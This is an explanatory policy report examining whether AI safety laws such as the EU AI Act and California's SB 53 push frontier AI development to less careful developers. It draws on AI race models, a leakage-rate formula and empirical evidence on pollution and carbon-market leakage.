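# Does AI safety regulation push frontier development to less careful developers?

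## What is the claim, and who makes it?

AI safety regulation requires companies building the most capable AI systems to test them, document them and report what goes wrong. As of December 2026, the main examples are the European Union's AI Act and a few American state laws. A common objection is that such laws push risky work to countries or companies they don't cover, instead of stopping it, and that the developers who continue the work are less careful than those who gave it up. If so, a safety rule could leave the world more dangerous than having no rule.

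The objection is about frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, and about binding rules, meaning legal duties that carry penalties, as opposed to a company's voluntary promises. It has four steps, and it fails if any one of them fails:

1. A rule raises costs or causes delays for the developers it covers.
2. Those developers do less of the activity in question.
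3. Some of that activity reappears among developers whom the rule does not cover.
4. The developers who take it up are less careful.

Displacement is activity that a rule removes from the developers it covers and that reappears among developers it does not cover. The leakage rate is the share of the lost activity that reappears this way, from 0 for none to 1 for all. Several things can prevent a rule from pushing development to less careful developers. The rule can cost so little to comply with that nobody does less. A developer can drop a project that no one else has the money to pick up. Or the project can go to a company that tests its models more thoroughly than the first one did, in which case the rule has unintentionally done some good.

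### Where the work could go, and to whom

People who make the claim usually mean that developers will move abroad or that foreign developers will expand in their place. A rule could also push work to open-weight models if it made closed models slower or more expensive to use and customers switched. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's trained parameters, and its maker cannot recall them.

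The remaining destination is a rival company, which may be in the same state. California's frontier law, SB 53, imposes some duties on every frontier developer and others only on those with annual gross revenues above $500 million, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. A smaller Californian competitor therefore has fewer duties than a large one.

In this report, a less careful developer is one that does less on five observable safety practices: testing before release, outside evaluation, security of model weights (the trained parameters), a published safety framework, and incident reporting. Researchers can look these up for a developer in Hangzhou as well as for one in San Francisco, which helps keep "less careful" from coming to mean "foreign" or "a company I distrust". The measure is rough, because it gives no single ranking when a company publishes an elaborate framework but guards its weights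 badly, and it reveals little about how good the tests are.

### Four outcomes that people confuse

The most literal version of the claim is that developers relocate, by moving their staff, training runs or legal seat. Such moves should show up in company registers, job listings and data-centre contracts.

A withheld release is a different event, in which a company launches a model or feature elsewhere but delays it in a given market or never offers it there. The model is still trained where it would have been anyway, so a less careful developer gains only if customers in that market switch to it. OpenAI's 2023 warning that it might leave the EU was mostly a threat of this kind, since the company built its models in California. The same threat now appears inside the United States. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reported that Matt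 Schruers, head of the tech trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), warned that inconsistent state requirements could lead some services to withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult. Schruers expected the heaviest burden to fall on smaller businesses, which do not train frontier models.

A rival's gain in market share fits the claim only if the rule caused the gain and the rival escapes the rule. A rival with a better or cheaper product would have gained share anyway, and one that sells in the same market usually has to follow the same rule.

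A region may also grow slowly because it lacks capital, cheap electricity or large technology companies, even though no development has left it. Estimates of the cost of regulation often measure slower growth rather than relocation. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that overriding state AI laws would gain the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. Even if the figure is correct, it measures forgone growth and doesn't show whether any frontier work moved to another developer.

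### Three statements of the claim

The most important statements come from people who take catastrophic risk from AI seriously, and all of these statements are about pausing AI development.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, gave one of the fullest versions in a 2023 essay against an AI pause. She argued that a pause would damage alignment research (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) by confining it to models no stronger than GPT-4. She also argued that computer hardware would keep improving during the pause, so capabilities would jump when it ended. Finally, she argued that a pause would push research underground and into countries with looser rules.

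That last argument depends on the difference between the pause one might wish for and the pause governments would actually enact. Belrose thought a treaty among all the capable countries very unlikely, because each would gain by staying out or cheating. So she considered a pause in one or more Western countries. She predicted that secret labs inside those countries would rent computing power abroad, and that the least safety-minded researchers would join labs with headquarters elsewhere, often without leaving home. Governments outside the pause would try to attract investment to get ahead. Legal labs would design around the definition of a frontier model, for instance by building one with fewer parameters than GPT-4 that used them more efficiently. Labs could make this last move without going abroad. It is a form of regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging one's location, structure or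 product to fall under a lighter rule.

Her prediction about researchers gives a reason for the final step of the argument. If the people who most object to a safety rule are those who care least about safety, they are the ones who will leave, and places outside the rule will end up with less careful researchers than places inside it. She mostly assumed, rather than argued, that illegal labs and foreign governments would be less careful. She also assumed that AI would keep improving outside the pause at a somewhat reduced pace, which concedes that a pause would prevent some development rather than move all of it elsewhere.

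Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a narrower remark the same year in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023). He considered a pause on large training runs in the West alone, with no pause on new computing hardware. He judged its effect on catastrophic risk ambiguous, and the two main drawbacks he gave were faster catch-up later, with more hardware, and "driving AI development into laxer jurisdictions". He still supported regulation. In the next paragraph of the post, he wrote that governments sharing his view of the risk should already have domestic policies that would often cause temporary slowdowns, such as requiring extra protective measures before a developer trains a larger model than any that exists. He thought a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately.

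A reader asked Christiano which laxer jurisdictions were ready to take the talent and hardware, given that Silicon Valley was already close to the laxest place on Earth for technology. Christiano answered that once the West paused, anyone who had not paused would be much laxer by comparison. In his view, no jurisdiction had rules that meaningfully reduced catastrophic risk, though the US, the EU and the UK came closest. He expected an American pause to slow AI materially and development to rebound later towards its old path, but he did not know whether the rebound would be 10, 50 or 90 per cent.

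That range is wide enough to support either side. A rebound also includes paused developers catching up after they resume, which is delay rather than displacement, so the range isn't quite a leakage rate. Christiano acknowledged that he was assuming the places that would gain were less careful, in the sense of being less inclined to regulate risk.

The most recent of these statements is by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a 2026 paper on the best timing for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Most of the paper assumes that someone can choose the arrival date. Near the end he drops that assumption and lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or the campaign for one, could go wrong. One is that work may go underground or "shift towards less scrupulous actors or less cooperative states". Another is an exemption for national security, which would move AI from civilian projects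 to the regulating state's own military projects, with less transparency and perhaps less competent alignment work.

Bostrom presents these as possibilities and doesn't assign probabilities to them. He also says that his timing analysis does not by itself imply particular policies. The risk of displacement varies considerably with the kind of pause he describes. It is small when a leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. An international ban without tight enforcement carries a much larger risk, since development would continue only in states that refused to join and in secret programmes run by members that cheated.

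One reply to his list is that a pause that some developers escape has failed, and its faults are not an argument against a pause that works. The logic is fair, but it offers little reassurance about actual rules, because none of them covers the whole world.

### A pause is a much stronger measure than a duty to test

Suppose obeying a rule costs a developer *C* and escaping it costs *M*, including the move and any lost customers. The developer has a reason to escape when *C* is greater than *M*. Under a pause, *C* is everything the company hoped to earn from its next models during the pause. Under a duty to test and report, *C* is staff time, fees and perhaps some weeks of delay. *M* may be much the same in both cases. So Belrose, Christiano and Bostrom could all be right about a pause even if the AI Act drove no development elsewhere.

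Someone who believes the claim could reasonably answer that a safety requirement can amount to a pause. Christiano noted that some of the protective measures he would require, such as major improvements in information security, might take a fairly long time, and a developer who must wait for them is in effect pausing. Bostrom thought that a law permitting development only once a system met safety standards might be better in theory than a ban, but doubted that anyone could specify the criteria precisely enough. He also estimated that the leading developer was only a few months ahead. With a lead that short, even a modest delay could change who gets there first.

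### The rules in force

Existing laws are among the lighter forms of regulation. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it applies in stages. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* sets out these stages, including the 2026 changes.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
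| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties; transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties on high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices |

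The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. It places heavier duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, its category for the most capable models, and presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 operations. These providers must also notify the European Commission, assess and mitigate risks, and report incidents, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The legal text, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, also requires model evaluation with documented adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. The risks covered include chemical and biological incidents,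 cyber offence and loss of control, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Several of these duties match the practices that define a careful developer, and none of them caps the size of a model.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). These powers reach any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's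 *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Anyone testing the claim therefore has only about four months of developers' behaviour under the threat of fines to study. Any developer that changed course before August 2026 did so in anticipation of these powers, or to meet duties that the Commission could not yet enforce.

The EU AI Act's duties on frontier models kept their original dates, though news of a "delayed" Act can suggest otherwise. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, which concern uses of AI such as screening job applicants. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) traces that delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

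In the United States, the binding frontier rules come from the states. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists SB 53's main requirements as published safety frameworks and transparency reports, shared assessments of catastrophic risk, channels for reporting critical safety incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) describes. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has its own frontier law, SB 315. China and other countries also have binding AI rules.

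Companies that dislike a rule can also try to change it rather than move development elsewhere. Colorado rewrote its 2024 AI Act before any court had ruled on lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department. The replacement relies on notices, and the privacy group EPIC complained that it drops many testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A December 2025 executive order set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but no federal statute overrides them.

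The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. As introduced in July 2026, it would have barred states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is now reworking it to override only weaker state laws, and may proceed without her Republican partner. Democrats take control of the House in January. If her version passes, California's stricter duties would remain in force alongside a federal minimum, and a developer would gain less by moving to another state.

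## When would displacement make the world less safe?

A rule can displace some work and still make the world safer. If a law drives one training run in a hundred to a reckless developer and makes the rest somewhat safer, it has probably done more good than harm. If it drives away thirty and barely changes the rest, it may well have done net harm.

### The break-even leakage rate

To compare these cases, count frontier development in units of activity, such as large training runs, and give each unit an expected amount of harm. The calculation needs six quantities:

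- A is the covered developers' activity before the rule.
- D is the activity that the rule removes from them.
- L is the leakage rate, the share of D that reappears elsewhere.
- h_C is the risk per unit of covered activity before the rule.
- h_R is the risk per unit of the covered activity that remains.
- h_L is the risk per unit of the activity that reappears elsewhere.

Before the rule, the covered developers' work carries a total risk of A × h_C. Afterwards they do A − D units at a risk of h_R each, and L × D units reappear elsewhere at a risk of h_L each. The rule backfires if it adds more risk elsewhere than it removes from the covered developers:

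L × D × h_L > A × h_C − (A − D) × h_R

Work that uncovered developers were doing anyway drops out, as long as the rule doesn't change how they do it.

Suppose, for illustration, that covered developers do 100 units of work, each with a risk of 1. A rule drives away 10 units and cuts the risk of the remaining 90 to 0.8 each, so risk among covered developers falls from 100 to 72, a reduction of 28. If the developers who pick up displaced work have a risk of 3 per unit, they would add 30 by picking up all 10 units. The break-even leakage rate is therefore 28 ÷ 30, or about 0.93. In this example, the rule increases total risk only if more than about 93% of the displaced work is done elsewhere.

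Now suppose a more burdensome and less useful rule drives away 30 units and cuts the risk of each remaining unit only to 0.95. Risk among covered developers falls by 33.5, but the displaced work could add up to 90, so the rule increases total risk if more than about 37 per cent of that work reappears elsewhere. The table adds two further cases with the same A, h_C and h_L.

| Rule | D | h_R | Risk removed | Risk added if everything reappears | Break-even L |
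|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and effective | 10 | 0.8 | 28 | 30 | 0.93 |
| Burdensome and weak | 30 | 0.95 | 33.5 | 90 | 0.37 |
| Cheap and useless | 10 | 1 | 10 | 30 | 0.33 |
| Complete pause | 100 | none remains | 100 | 300 | 0.33 |

It's easier to see why the answers differ after rearranging the condition. The break-even rate equals

h_C ÷ h_L + ((A − D) ÷ D) × ((h_C − h_R) ÷ h_L)

The first term is the old risk divided by the risk elsewhere, which is one third in all four cases. The second term is the margin a rule adds by making the remaining work safer. A complete pause adds no margin because no work remains. Christiano's range of 10 to 90 per cent for the rebound after a pause is not quite a leakage rate, but it includes values both below and above one third.

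If the developers who take up the work are no more dangerous than the covered ones were, the first term is at least 1. No amount of leakage can then make the rule backfire, provided the rule doesn't make the remaining work riskier. If all the work leaks, the burdensome rule backfires when the new developers are 12 per cent more dangerous than the old ones, while the cheap and effective rule backfires only when they are 2.8 times as dangerous.

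Real-world estimates of h_R would need careful interpretation. If the least safety-minded researchers leave, as Belrose predicted, the average risk among those who stay will fall even if the rule has made nobody more careful. The formula still gives the right total, because it compares all the risk before and after the rule. But a regulator who saw safer companies at home would be wrong to conclude that the rule had improved them.

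Economists have tried to measure L for rules on pollution and banking. The values of h are much harder to find because no one has measured the rate of catastrophes per training run.

### When the leader matters more than the total

The formula adds up risks across developers, which is a fair approximation for harms such as fraud, where each additional careless model gives criminals another tool. But at the frontier, the danger may depend mostly on who first builds an extremely powerful system and how careful they were. A rule could then increase the danger by slowing a careful leader until a careless rival overtakes it, even if the rule moved no training runs.

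In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gave the standard model of this problem. They assume that the first AI will be powerful enough to transform the world and that several teams compete to build it. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing one.

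In a simple example, a leader has a capability of 1.5 and a rival has a capability of 1.0. The rival takes few precautions, with a safety level of 0.2, so it scores 0.8. For now, everyone's choices stay fixed except where the rule requires a change.

| Rule | Leader's score | Rival's score | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (leader chooses safety 0.4) | 1.1 | 0.8 | Leader | 0.6 |
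| Leader must reach 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Leader | 0.4 |
| Leader must reach 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Rival | 0.8 |
| Both must reach 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Leader | 0.2 |

A moderate rule that applies only to the leader makes the world safer, but a strict one makes it more dangerous than having no rule. The change comes at a safety level of 0.7, which is the rival's safety plus the leader's advantage in capability. The chance of disaster is about 30 per cent just below that level and 80 per cent just above it. A regulator who can't regulate the rival therefore needs to know how large the lead is. This problem doesn't arise if the same strict rule covers both companies.

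Leakage is zero in every row of the table. The rival does the same work with or without the rule, and only the win passes from one developer to the other. Someone could therefore measure displacement carefully, find none, and miss this effect.

Real competitors would react to each other, and Armstrong and colleagues modelled the results. How teams react depends on their enmity, e. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

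In the earlier example, the leader must reach a safety level of 0.8, and the rival can win with any safety level below 0.3. Winning is then worth just under 0.3 to the rival at best. If the rival lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability 0.8, which is worth 0.8 × (1 − e) to the rival. The rival therefore races only if e is greater than 0.625. Below that value, even the strict rule on the leader alone does no damage, because the rival prefers a careful competitor's success to a 70 per cent chance of causing disaster itself. In the paper's general result for teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

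The number of teams also matters. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is at its maximum. The paper's formula then gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster with two teams and 80 per cent with five. Halving the enmity lowers those figures to zero and 60 per cent. This is a reason to worry about displaced researchers who start new labs rather than join existing ones, since they would add competitors. But more teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take risks, and the winner is less likely to be a weak team when there are more competitors.

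Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can increase the danger. With two teams, maximum enmity and the same range of capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if the teams know their own capabilities, and is the same if they know each other's. A law that made companies publish how capable their unreleased models were could increase the danger in the same way. The paper did not model the publication of safety practices, which is closer to what SB 53 requires.

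I would not lean heavily on any of these percentages.

These results come from a model in which only the winner of the race can do harm. In practice, several companies sell frontier models at the same time, and someone who wants to make a weapon can use the second-best one. The race model fits better if the first very powerful system gives its owner a lasting advantage. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory.

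The model also assumes that each increase in safety reduces speed by the same amount. A newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, as described by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, keeps a version of this assumption, in that companies cannot spend the same resources on both speed and safety. That is plausible for a duty to delay a launch until outside testers have finished. It is much less plausible for a duty to publish a safety framework, which a large company can meet with a few members of staff while its training runs continue. If a rule doesn't slow the leading company, it can't make that company lose its lead in this way.

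### Is it dangerous for a rival to catch up?

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled two states competing for a military or political advantage from a risky technology in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft they marked as preliminary. They found that a narrower gap between the competitors is more dangerous only in some races, though people who worry about losing the lead tend to assume this holds generally.

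Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. In every period it can wait or deploy a version of the technology as powerful as it chooses, up to the limit of what it can build. The most powerful version gives it the best chance of winning, but also the greatest chance of a disaster that harms both states. A state at the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely. Waiting therefore makes a state safer, but the other state may win first.

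The main result in *Safety Not Guaranteed* is that the shared risk can rise or fall when the state that is behind catches up, depending on how hostile the two states are and how capable the laggard is. If they are bitter enemies and the laggard is fairly capable, it takes the risk of deploying technology that it doesn't yet understand. Catching up then lowers the shared risk, because the laggard can compete with a version it understands better. If enmity is only moderate, or the laggard's technology is too weak to give it much chance of winning, it holds back, and catching up raises the shared risk.

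So a critic of regulation has to show both that a rule would let a rival close the gap and that the rival is currently holding back and would stop doing so. A supporter who says that a closer race would be calmer has to show the reverse, that the rival is not holding back now and would start to. In the model, the gap closes because the laggard learns more. That is close to what happens if a rule gives a rival time to catch up, but a rule that made the leader less capable would be a different case.

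Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the total risk, because states become more willing to use it. In one of their examples, with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can build if each attempt has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing disaster. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard can hold back. Above 20 per cent, the leader can too. A safety improvement that lowered the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore bring both states back into a reckless race. In the earlier formula, h_R can fall while the amount of dangerous activity rises. Once both states are deploying at every stage, further safety improvements reduce the total risk.

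The authors warned against using their results to justify helping one great power catch up or pull further ahead. They thought reducing enmity might work better, and in their model greater enmity never lowers the risk. When a race had several possible outcomes, they studied the least dangerous one, so their figures are something like a best case. They also modelled states, and it is unclear whether two companies in the same city feel enough enmity to gamble in the same way. The answer could be different for a race within California than for one between the United States and China.

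### When safety work moves between companies

In the formula, a rule that displaces no work backfires only if h_R is greater than h_C, meaning that the rule makes the covered work itself more dangerous. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, showed how this could happen when two companies build a product one after the other.

The original developer makes a general-purpose model and chooses how much to invest in its safety. An application company then adapts the model, for instance to summarise doctors' notes, and can make it safer before selling the product. They share the revenue, which increases with the product's safety. Each pays for its own safety work, and doubling that work quadruples its cost. A regulator may set a minimum safety level for the developer's model, the finished product, or both.

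In the simplest version of the model, revenue equals the product's safety level, the companies split it equally, and their costs are the same. Without a rule, each company contributes 0.25, and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Each company's share of the revenue is 0.25 and its cost is 0.0625, so its profit is 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the application company to sell a product with a safety level of at least 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 that the companies already reach. The application company must meet this requirement however little safety work the developer does, so the developer can do none and still collect half the revenue. This raises the developer's profit to 0.245. The application company does all the safety work and barely breaks even, and the product's safety level falls to 0.49.

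The loss is small at 0.49 but grows if the minimum is lower. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 leads the developer to stop investing, and the product then meets the minimum exactly. At the bottom of that range, the product loses a quarter of its original safety. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer would lose too much revenue by withdrawing. A minimum of 0.6 makes the product safer but leaves the application company with no profit.

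Laufer compares this to food inspection in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East, 2026). If restaurants must check every ingredient and their suppliers have no duties, the suppliers have a reason to relax their own checks.

Standards on both companies can produce a much better result. Suppose the developer's model must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1. Each company contributes 0.5, safety doubles, and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. A promise would not have achieved this, because once the developer had done its share, the application company would earn more by adding only 0.25 than the agreed 0.5, and the developer would foresee this. A binding rule lets each company rely on the other to do its part. It also gives companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation, which counts against the view that safety rules are always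 a burden they will try to escape.

In a revised version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues let companies invest in performance as well as safety. Some rules still backfire whenever costs would lead both companies to invest in both qualities without a rule. A rule backfires only if the level it requires is at or below what the companies would have reached anyway, and never if it applies to the original developer alone. Letting the companies negotiate how to divide the revenue does not prevent backfiring.

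The mathematical model covers one developer and one application company, with the cost curve described above. Laufer and colleagues leave open what happens when several developers compete, which matters a good deal here because an application company that received an unsafe model could buy from someone else. They also assume that an application company can only make a model safer, though they acknowledge that adapting a model can weaken its safeguards, especially if its weights are open. Laufer says in Fast Company Middle East that the mathematical model does not measure any existing law.

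The theoretical model is still useful for judging which laws to worry about. Politicians often propose to regulate uses of AI but not the underlying AI models, and modest duties of that kind are the ones that backfire in the theoretical model. The EU currently has closer to the opposite arrangement, since its duties on general-purpose AI models already apply and its duties on high-risk uses have been postponed.

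## How much activity moved when pollution, banking and data were regulated?

Economists have about fifty years of data on pollution rules, less on bank capital rules, and eight years on Europe's data-protection law. They usually estimate a rule's effect with a method called difference in differences. They take the change in a regulated group after the rule starts and subtract the change in an unregulated group over the same period. This cancels out anything that affects both groups equally, such as a recession.

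On its own, the method can't distinguish output that moved from output that disappeared. Suppose a regulated factory shifts 10 tonnes of output to an identical unregulated one. The regulated factory now produces 20 tonnes less than the other, the same gap as if it had cut 20 tonnes and moved none. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher needs a further comparison with firms that couldn't have received the displaced work, and some well-known studies don't have one.

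### Pollution rules move little on average

Economists use the term "pollution haven hypothesis" for the claim that strict pollution rules raise costs and push dirty production to places with lax rules. Dechezleprêtre and Sato's 2017 review, *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, found short-run losses of trade, jobs and plants, mostly in a small set of energy-intensive industries. These losses were small relative to general trends in production. The review covers only studies of what happened after a rule took effect, not forecasts from economic models.

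Some estimates are tiny. In an earlier study of 42 countries and 62 manufacturing sectors, Dechezleprêtre and Sato used energy prices as a stand-in for carbon prices, since a carbon price works largely by making energy more expensive. When the gap in energy prices between two countries widened by 10 per cent, imports rose by 0.2 per cent. Levinson and Taylor reported larger estimates. They found that a 1 per cent rise in American spending on pollution control was associated with 0.4 per cent more net imports from Mexico and 0.6 per cent more from Canada, though Levinson later argued that this did not prove the spending caused the imports.

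The low cost of compliance explains much of this. In 2005 the average American manufacturing plant spent 0.4 per cent of its turnover on complying with environmental rules, and even paper mills, steelworks and oil refineries spent only about 1 per cent. Saving that much would not justify building a new steelworks far from its customers, so *C*, the cost of obeying, was far below *M*, the cost of escaping.

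Distance also affects how much activity moves. Levinson found that differences in environmental regulation between American states had no systematic influence on where manufacturers opened plants. But List and co-authors found that, within New York State, counties under the Clean Air Act's stricter regime attracted nearly 63 per cent fewer relocating plants than counties under its lighter one. Dechezleprêtre and Sato suggest that regulation has more influence within a small area because the other factors that decide where a plant goes vary less there. By that reasoning, a developer avoiding a Californian AI law would find another American state a much closer substitute than another continent.

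The Clean Air Act also illustrates the double-counting problem. Greenstone estimated that strictly regulated counties lost around 590,000 jobs between 1972 and 1987, or 3.4 per cent of American manufacturing employment. Some of those jobs probably moved to counties with lighter rules, as Dechezleprêtre and Sato point out, so the national loss was smaller.

Evidence on investment abroad is mixed. Hanna found that American multinationals with plants in strictly regulated counties increased their foreign assets by 5.3 per cent and their foreign output by 9 per cent. Manderson and Kneller, using British data, found that firms with high compliance costs were no more likely than others to open foreign subsidiaries.

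Supporters of AI regulation can overstate what this literature shows. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites Dechezleprêtre and Sato's review while arguing that well-designed rules often help technological progress, and credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and BYD. The review contains strong evidence that rules lead firms to invent cleaner technology, including a 30 per cent rise in low-carbon innovation among companies in the EU carbon market, relative to a control group. But it found no evidence that such inventions offset the cost of the rules for regulated firms.

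### Europe's carbon market

The EU Emissions Trading System requires roughly 12,000 power stations and factories to surrender an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. A company that needs more allowances than it has must buy the rest. If production had moved abroad in response, Europe should have imported more of the goods that take the most carbon to make, or exported fewer of them.

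Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, looked for carbon leakage in trade data, measuring both the value of the goods and the carbon emitted in making them, and found no evidence of it. In the discussion version of the paper, they used four measures of how strict the EU ETS was for each sector and examined both net trade and trade between pairs of countries. In preliminary results, they reported that carbon costs varied widely, from 0.1 to 50 per cent of a product's final price, and found no link between those costs and changes in import intensity.

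According to the OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts*, the market cut emissions by 10 per cent between 2005 and 2012, and its economic effects on firms were either insignificant or positive. That looks like the "cheap and effective" rule in the earlier table, which removes little activity and makes the rest cleaner.

The EU helped keep the cost of complying with its carbon market low. Allowances were plentiful and cheap for most of the first decade, and industries that the EU considered at risk of leakage received them free, up to an efficiency benchmark. By the end of 2009, these industries made up 60 per cent of manufacturing and mining sectors, representing 95 per cent of emissions (CE Delft, 2021). A plant that closed stopped receiving free allowances, so they rewarded firms for staying. Free allocation has continued in the market's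 current phase (Hagendorn, Hattemer and Kalantzis, *A positive trade-off*, 2024), but it has shrunk, and prices have risen a good deal since 2018. The absence of leakage in the early years is therefore weak evidence about what an expensive rule would do.

### The firms that did move

The average effect across industries can be small even when the effect on one industry is large. Yamazaki estimated that British Columbia's carbon tax, whose revenue the province returned to taxpayers, raised total employment by 2 per cent between 2007 and 2013. But at a tax of 10 Canadian dollars a tonne, employment in basic chemicals fell by 30 per cent.

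The best evidence about which firms move comes from California. In January 2013 it became the only American state to cap greenhouse gases across industry. Plants emitting at least 25,000 tonnes a year had to hold allowances for their emissions. They received some for free and bought the rest at auction or from other firms. *Real Effects of Climate Policy* (Bartram, Hou and Kim, 2021) followed 2,806 plants belonging to 511 listed companies from 2010 to 2015. Seventy of the companies had plants both in California and in other states.

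They divided the companies by how hard it was for them to raise money, using measures such as size, credit ratings and payouts to shareholders. The data for this came from 2003 to 2008, so the carbon rule could not have affected the grouping. They then made two comparisons:

- Among companies with plants on both sides of the state line, they compared Californian plants with plants elsewhere. Emissions from the Californian plants of financially constrained companies fell by 33 per cent relative to the others.
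- Outside California, they compared plants whose owners also had Californian plants with plants whose owners had none. Among constrained companies, emissions from the first group rose by 29 per cent relative to the second.

The second comparison addresses the double-counting problem, because a company with no plants in California had nothing to move out of the state. When Bartram and colleagues allowed for different trends in each industry, the estimates fell to 28 and 18 per cent, the second only weakly statistically significant. Companies that could raise money easily did not shift emissions.

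An invented example shows why. Suppose production earns a return of 10 per cent in California and 8 per cent in Texas, and the carbon rule cuts the Californian return to 7 per cent. A company that can borrow freely produces in both states before and after the rule, because both are profitable. A company with money for only one moves from California to Texas, even though California would still make a profit.

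Constrained companies also tended to have underused plants. They moved production to plants that did similar work and had spare capacity, and moved more of it to those in nearby or lightly regulated states. They became more likely to sell their Californian plants, but no more likely to buy or sell plants in other states. The cost they were avoiding was modest, at about $20 million for a constrained company with high-emission plants, or 9 per cent of the average company's tax expense. For a company with an idle refinery in Louisiana, *M* is small, so even a small *C* is enough to make it move production.

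Total emissions from constrained companies with plants both inside and outside California rose by about 21 per cent after the rule began. Their leakage rate was above 1, meaning that their emissions rose more outside California than they fell inside it. Bartram and colleagues found no change in emissions per dollar of sales, which suggests that the plants outside California produced more rather than became dirtier.

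This result deserves some caution because it rests on fewer than forty constrained companies, slightly under half of those with plants both inside and outside California. It also depends somewhat on how "constrained" is defined, since the increase outside California was statistically significant under only three of the six individual measures. However, a placebo test that treated Texas or Louisiana as if it had introduced the rule found nothing similar. Bartram and colleagues kept the main conclusion in the version they published in 2022.

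### Multinationals and the role of the home country

*Exporting Pollution* (Ben-David, Jang and colleagues, 2021) examined the same question across borders, using surveys in which 1,970 large listed companies, headquartered in 48 countries, reported their carbon dioxide emissions by country from 2008 to 2015. A one-standard-deviation increase in the strictness of the home country's environmental policy went with 29 per cent lower emissions at home and up to 43 per cent higher emissions abroad. Direct emissions worldwide were still 441,000 tonnes lower per company, or 14 per cent of the average.

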